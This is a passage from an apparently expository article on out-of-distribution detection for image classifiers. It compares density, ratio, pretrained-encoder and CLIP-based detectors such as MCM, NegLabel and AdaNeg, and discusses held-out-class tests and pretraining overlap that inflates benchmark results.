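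A density model can also capture distinctions that don't matter. Li and colleagues imagine an ID dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If the two species are equally common, and so are the breeds within each, a single dog breed is a hundred times rarer than a single cat breed. A model that learns these frequencies will assign dogs a much lower density than cats, but this difference doesn't help detect an unseen class such as foxes.

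The limit applies to detectors that reduce an input to one number. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends an earlier proof that, for almost any such score, some other distribution produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the ID data. For example, if two dog photographs in the data both score 7, replacing one with a copy of the other changes the distribution of pictures but not the distribution of scores.

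Zhang and Wischik argue that the ratio is the principled score, and that several successful methods already use a ratio between two datasets. The methods differ mainly in how they construct the second dataset, which stands in for the unknown inputs. Outlier exposure can be understood the same way, with its collection of unrelated images as the second dataset.

### Encoders trained on more than the known classes

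A large pretrained encoder supplies outside knowledge less directly. Its training rewards representing many differences that the developer's labels don't require. Dietterich and Guyer added 80 auxiliary classes to a ten-class network, which had a similar effect on a small scale.

Li and colleagues compared 54 networks, covering nine designs and six kinds of pretraining, with the largest softmax probability as the detection score. AUROC rose roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy among networks with low to medium accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, networks with similar accuracy differed more in how well they detected new object classes, and the pretraining data mattered more.

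The largest encoders make new object classes easier to detect, but errors remain. With the maximum logit as the score, the FPR95 on new classes was 80.4% for a ResNet-50, 68.5% for a large CLIP network and 44.8% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest network tested. Even with DINOv2's features, the linear oracle's error (1 − AUROC) stayed above 5%.

DINOv2 dates from 2023, so newer encoders may leave less error. The larger problem is that existing scores fell well short of the oracle at every encoder size, largely because irrelevant feature directions obscured the useful ones. So a bigger encoder represents more of the relevant differences, but the developer still has to know which ones to use.

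### Class names as outside knowledge

With a vision-language model, a developer can state which differences matter by describing the known classes in words. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors of length 1 in a shared space. Training brings the vectors of matching images and captions close together.

A detector called MCM compares an image vector v with a text vector t_k for each known class name:

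S(x) = max_k exp(v · t_k / τ) / (exp(v · t_1 / τ) + … + exp(v · t_K / τ))

Here τ is a temperature. The formula is softmax with similarities in place of logits, and it has the same weakness. Suppose an airplane has a similarity of 0.20 to "cat" and 0.22 to "dog". With τ = 0.01, the score is 0.88, the same as for the ordinary classifier.

NegLabel, a later detector, adds thousands of words that are unlike the known class names. Its score is the share of the total that goes to known names:

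S(x) = (sum of exp(v · t / τ) over known names) / (sum of exp(v · t / τ) over known names and added words)

If "airplane" is one of the added words and has a similarity of 0.28, the score falls from 0.88 to about 0.003. The developer needs a word close enough to the image, but no airplane pictures. This may work less well for near-OOD inputs, because a rule that picks words unlike "cat" and "dog" may leave out "fox".

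*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested these detectors on the OpenOOD version of ImageNet. The table gives each detector's AUROC, and its first row is Zhang and colleagues' result for an ordinary ResNet-50. AdaNeg uses features from test images to update NegLabel's reference points for unknown classes.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
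|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability, ResNet-50 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| MCM | 0.601 | 0.848 |
| NegLabel | 0.752 | 0.949 |
| AdaNeg with NegLabel | 0.767 | 0.964 |
| New method | 0.858 | 0.977 |

Using only the names of known classes gave worse results than the old baseline on near-OOD images. Adding other words helped greatly with far-OOD images but only brought near-OOD detection back to the baseline. Names do seem to make a detector tolerant of changes in style. In a separate test with four OOD datasets, NegLabel's average FPR95 was 25.4% when the ID images were ordinary ImageNet photographs and 20.6% when they were the restyled pictures of ImageNet-R.

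Hu and colleagues attribute part of the remaining error to using text vectors to represent visual classes. They prove that the best reference vector for a class is a weighted combination of image vectors. A text vector may have a component that no such combination can produce. For vectors of length 1, if the component that image vectors can produce has length 0.6, the squared distance between the text vector and the best reference vector is at least 2 · (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. They argue that better wording alone can't close this "modality gap".

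The proof is limited because the distance it guarantees can fall to zero. The CLIP model in the main tests uses vectors of 512 numbers, so 512 independent image vectors can combine to produce any text vector. Still, other researchers have observed a clear separation between CLIP's image and text vectors, and the new method's results suggest that correcting for it helps.

The method starts with the text vectors and adjusts them as unlabelled test images arrive, while the encoders stay fixed. An image with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 adjusts the reference vectors of the known classes. An image with a score of 0.05 or less adjusts those of the unknown classes, and images in between change nothing. The method therefore relies on extreme NegLabel scores usually being right. If images of a new class scored 0.95 or more, they would move the known classes' reference vectors towards that class.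 A deployed system may also receive far fewer OOD images to learn from than a benchmark supplies.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a detector begins to receive pictures of unusually shiny animals, which could be real dogs photographed with a new camera or robot dogs. If the unlabelled pictures are the same in both cases, any method that adapts without labels will set the same threshold in both, so it must either flag the real dogs or accept the robot ones.

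### Holding out classes from the same dataset

Holding out some of a dataset's own classes as OOD removes most of the stylistic clues that help detectors on other benchmarks. Yang and colleagues call this an adjacent OOD test in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* In this test, networks trained without labels did little better than guessing on facial expressions and car models.

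The test also included two detectors that use outside or unlabelled knowledge. One used a diffusion model trained on the ID images without labels. It hid parts of each image in a checkerboard pattern, had the model fill them in, and measured the difference from the original. The other, CLIPN, is a zero-shot version of CLIP with an extra text encoder for negated descriptions. It received the class names but no training on the ID images. The table gives the AUROC.

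| Detector | Facial expressions | Car models | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, largest softmax probability | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| Diffusion model, better of two difference measures | 0.553 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, largest softmax probability | 0.587 | 0.765 | 0.805 |
| CLIPN, "compete to win" score | 0.470 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" score | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

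The diffusion model was close to chance on all three datasets. CLIPN failed only on faces, and on cars and food two of its three scores beat the classifier trained with labels. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the captions in CLIPN's training data. Many of these include the make and model of a car, but the word "angry" also appears with pictures that show no human face, such as an angry fist. The explanation is based on example captions rather than a controlled experiment, but it fits the results, since the amount of pretraining was the same for all three datasets and only the match between words and images differed.

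A developer can check in advance whether a model uses the class names as intended. If CLIP can't tell known facial expressions apart by name, the developer has little reason to trust it to recognise that a face shows none of them.

Outside knowledge can also solve only part of the problem. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues use a separate filter to check whether an input belongs to the right domain, such as chest X-rays. The filter catches images from other domains but does poorly on held-out classes from the same domain, so they pass the images it accepts to a second detector. Averaging the two scores instead would make each detector less effective on the inputs it handles well. Filtering first avoids this, but the second detector still has to find the new diseases.

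### What "unseen" means for a model trained on the web

For a classifier trained from scratch, a class missing from the label list is usually also missing from the training pictures. For a pretrained model, an unlisted class may not be new, because the encoder may already have been trained on pictures of it. For example, a driving system may have no label for sofas even though its encoder was trained on thousands of pictures of them.

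Benchmarks often treat classes missing from a classifier's label set as if the network had never seen them. Li and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while accuracy on the known classes barely changed. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on the "unseen" classes. Such overlap is much harder to check for in training sets gathered from the web. It may partly explain the high far-OOD results of CLIP-based detectors, because common objects and their names both appear widely online.

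Testing on classes that the encoder saw in pretraining is fair if the system will face the same kind of unknowns in use. A carmaker wants the detector to flag a sofa on the road, whether or not the encoder's training included sofas. But the result is weak evidence of how the detector will handle an object that first appears next year, or a disease that nobody has yet described. To estimate performance on those, a developer would need to test on private images, or on classes that first appeared after the pretraining data were collected.

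A new class may differ from the known ones in ways the model can already represent. An encoder trained on cars and living dogs, for example, could represent the difference between metal and fur without having seen a robot dog. CLIPN, however, did poorly at distinguishing known facial expressions from held-out ones, even though faces are common on the web. Detection therefore depends less on whether the training data contained the class than on whether the model represents what distinguishes it and the detection score uses that information.
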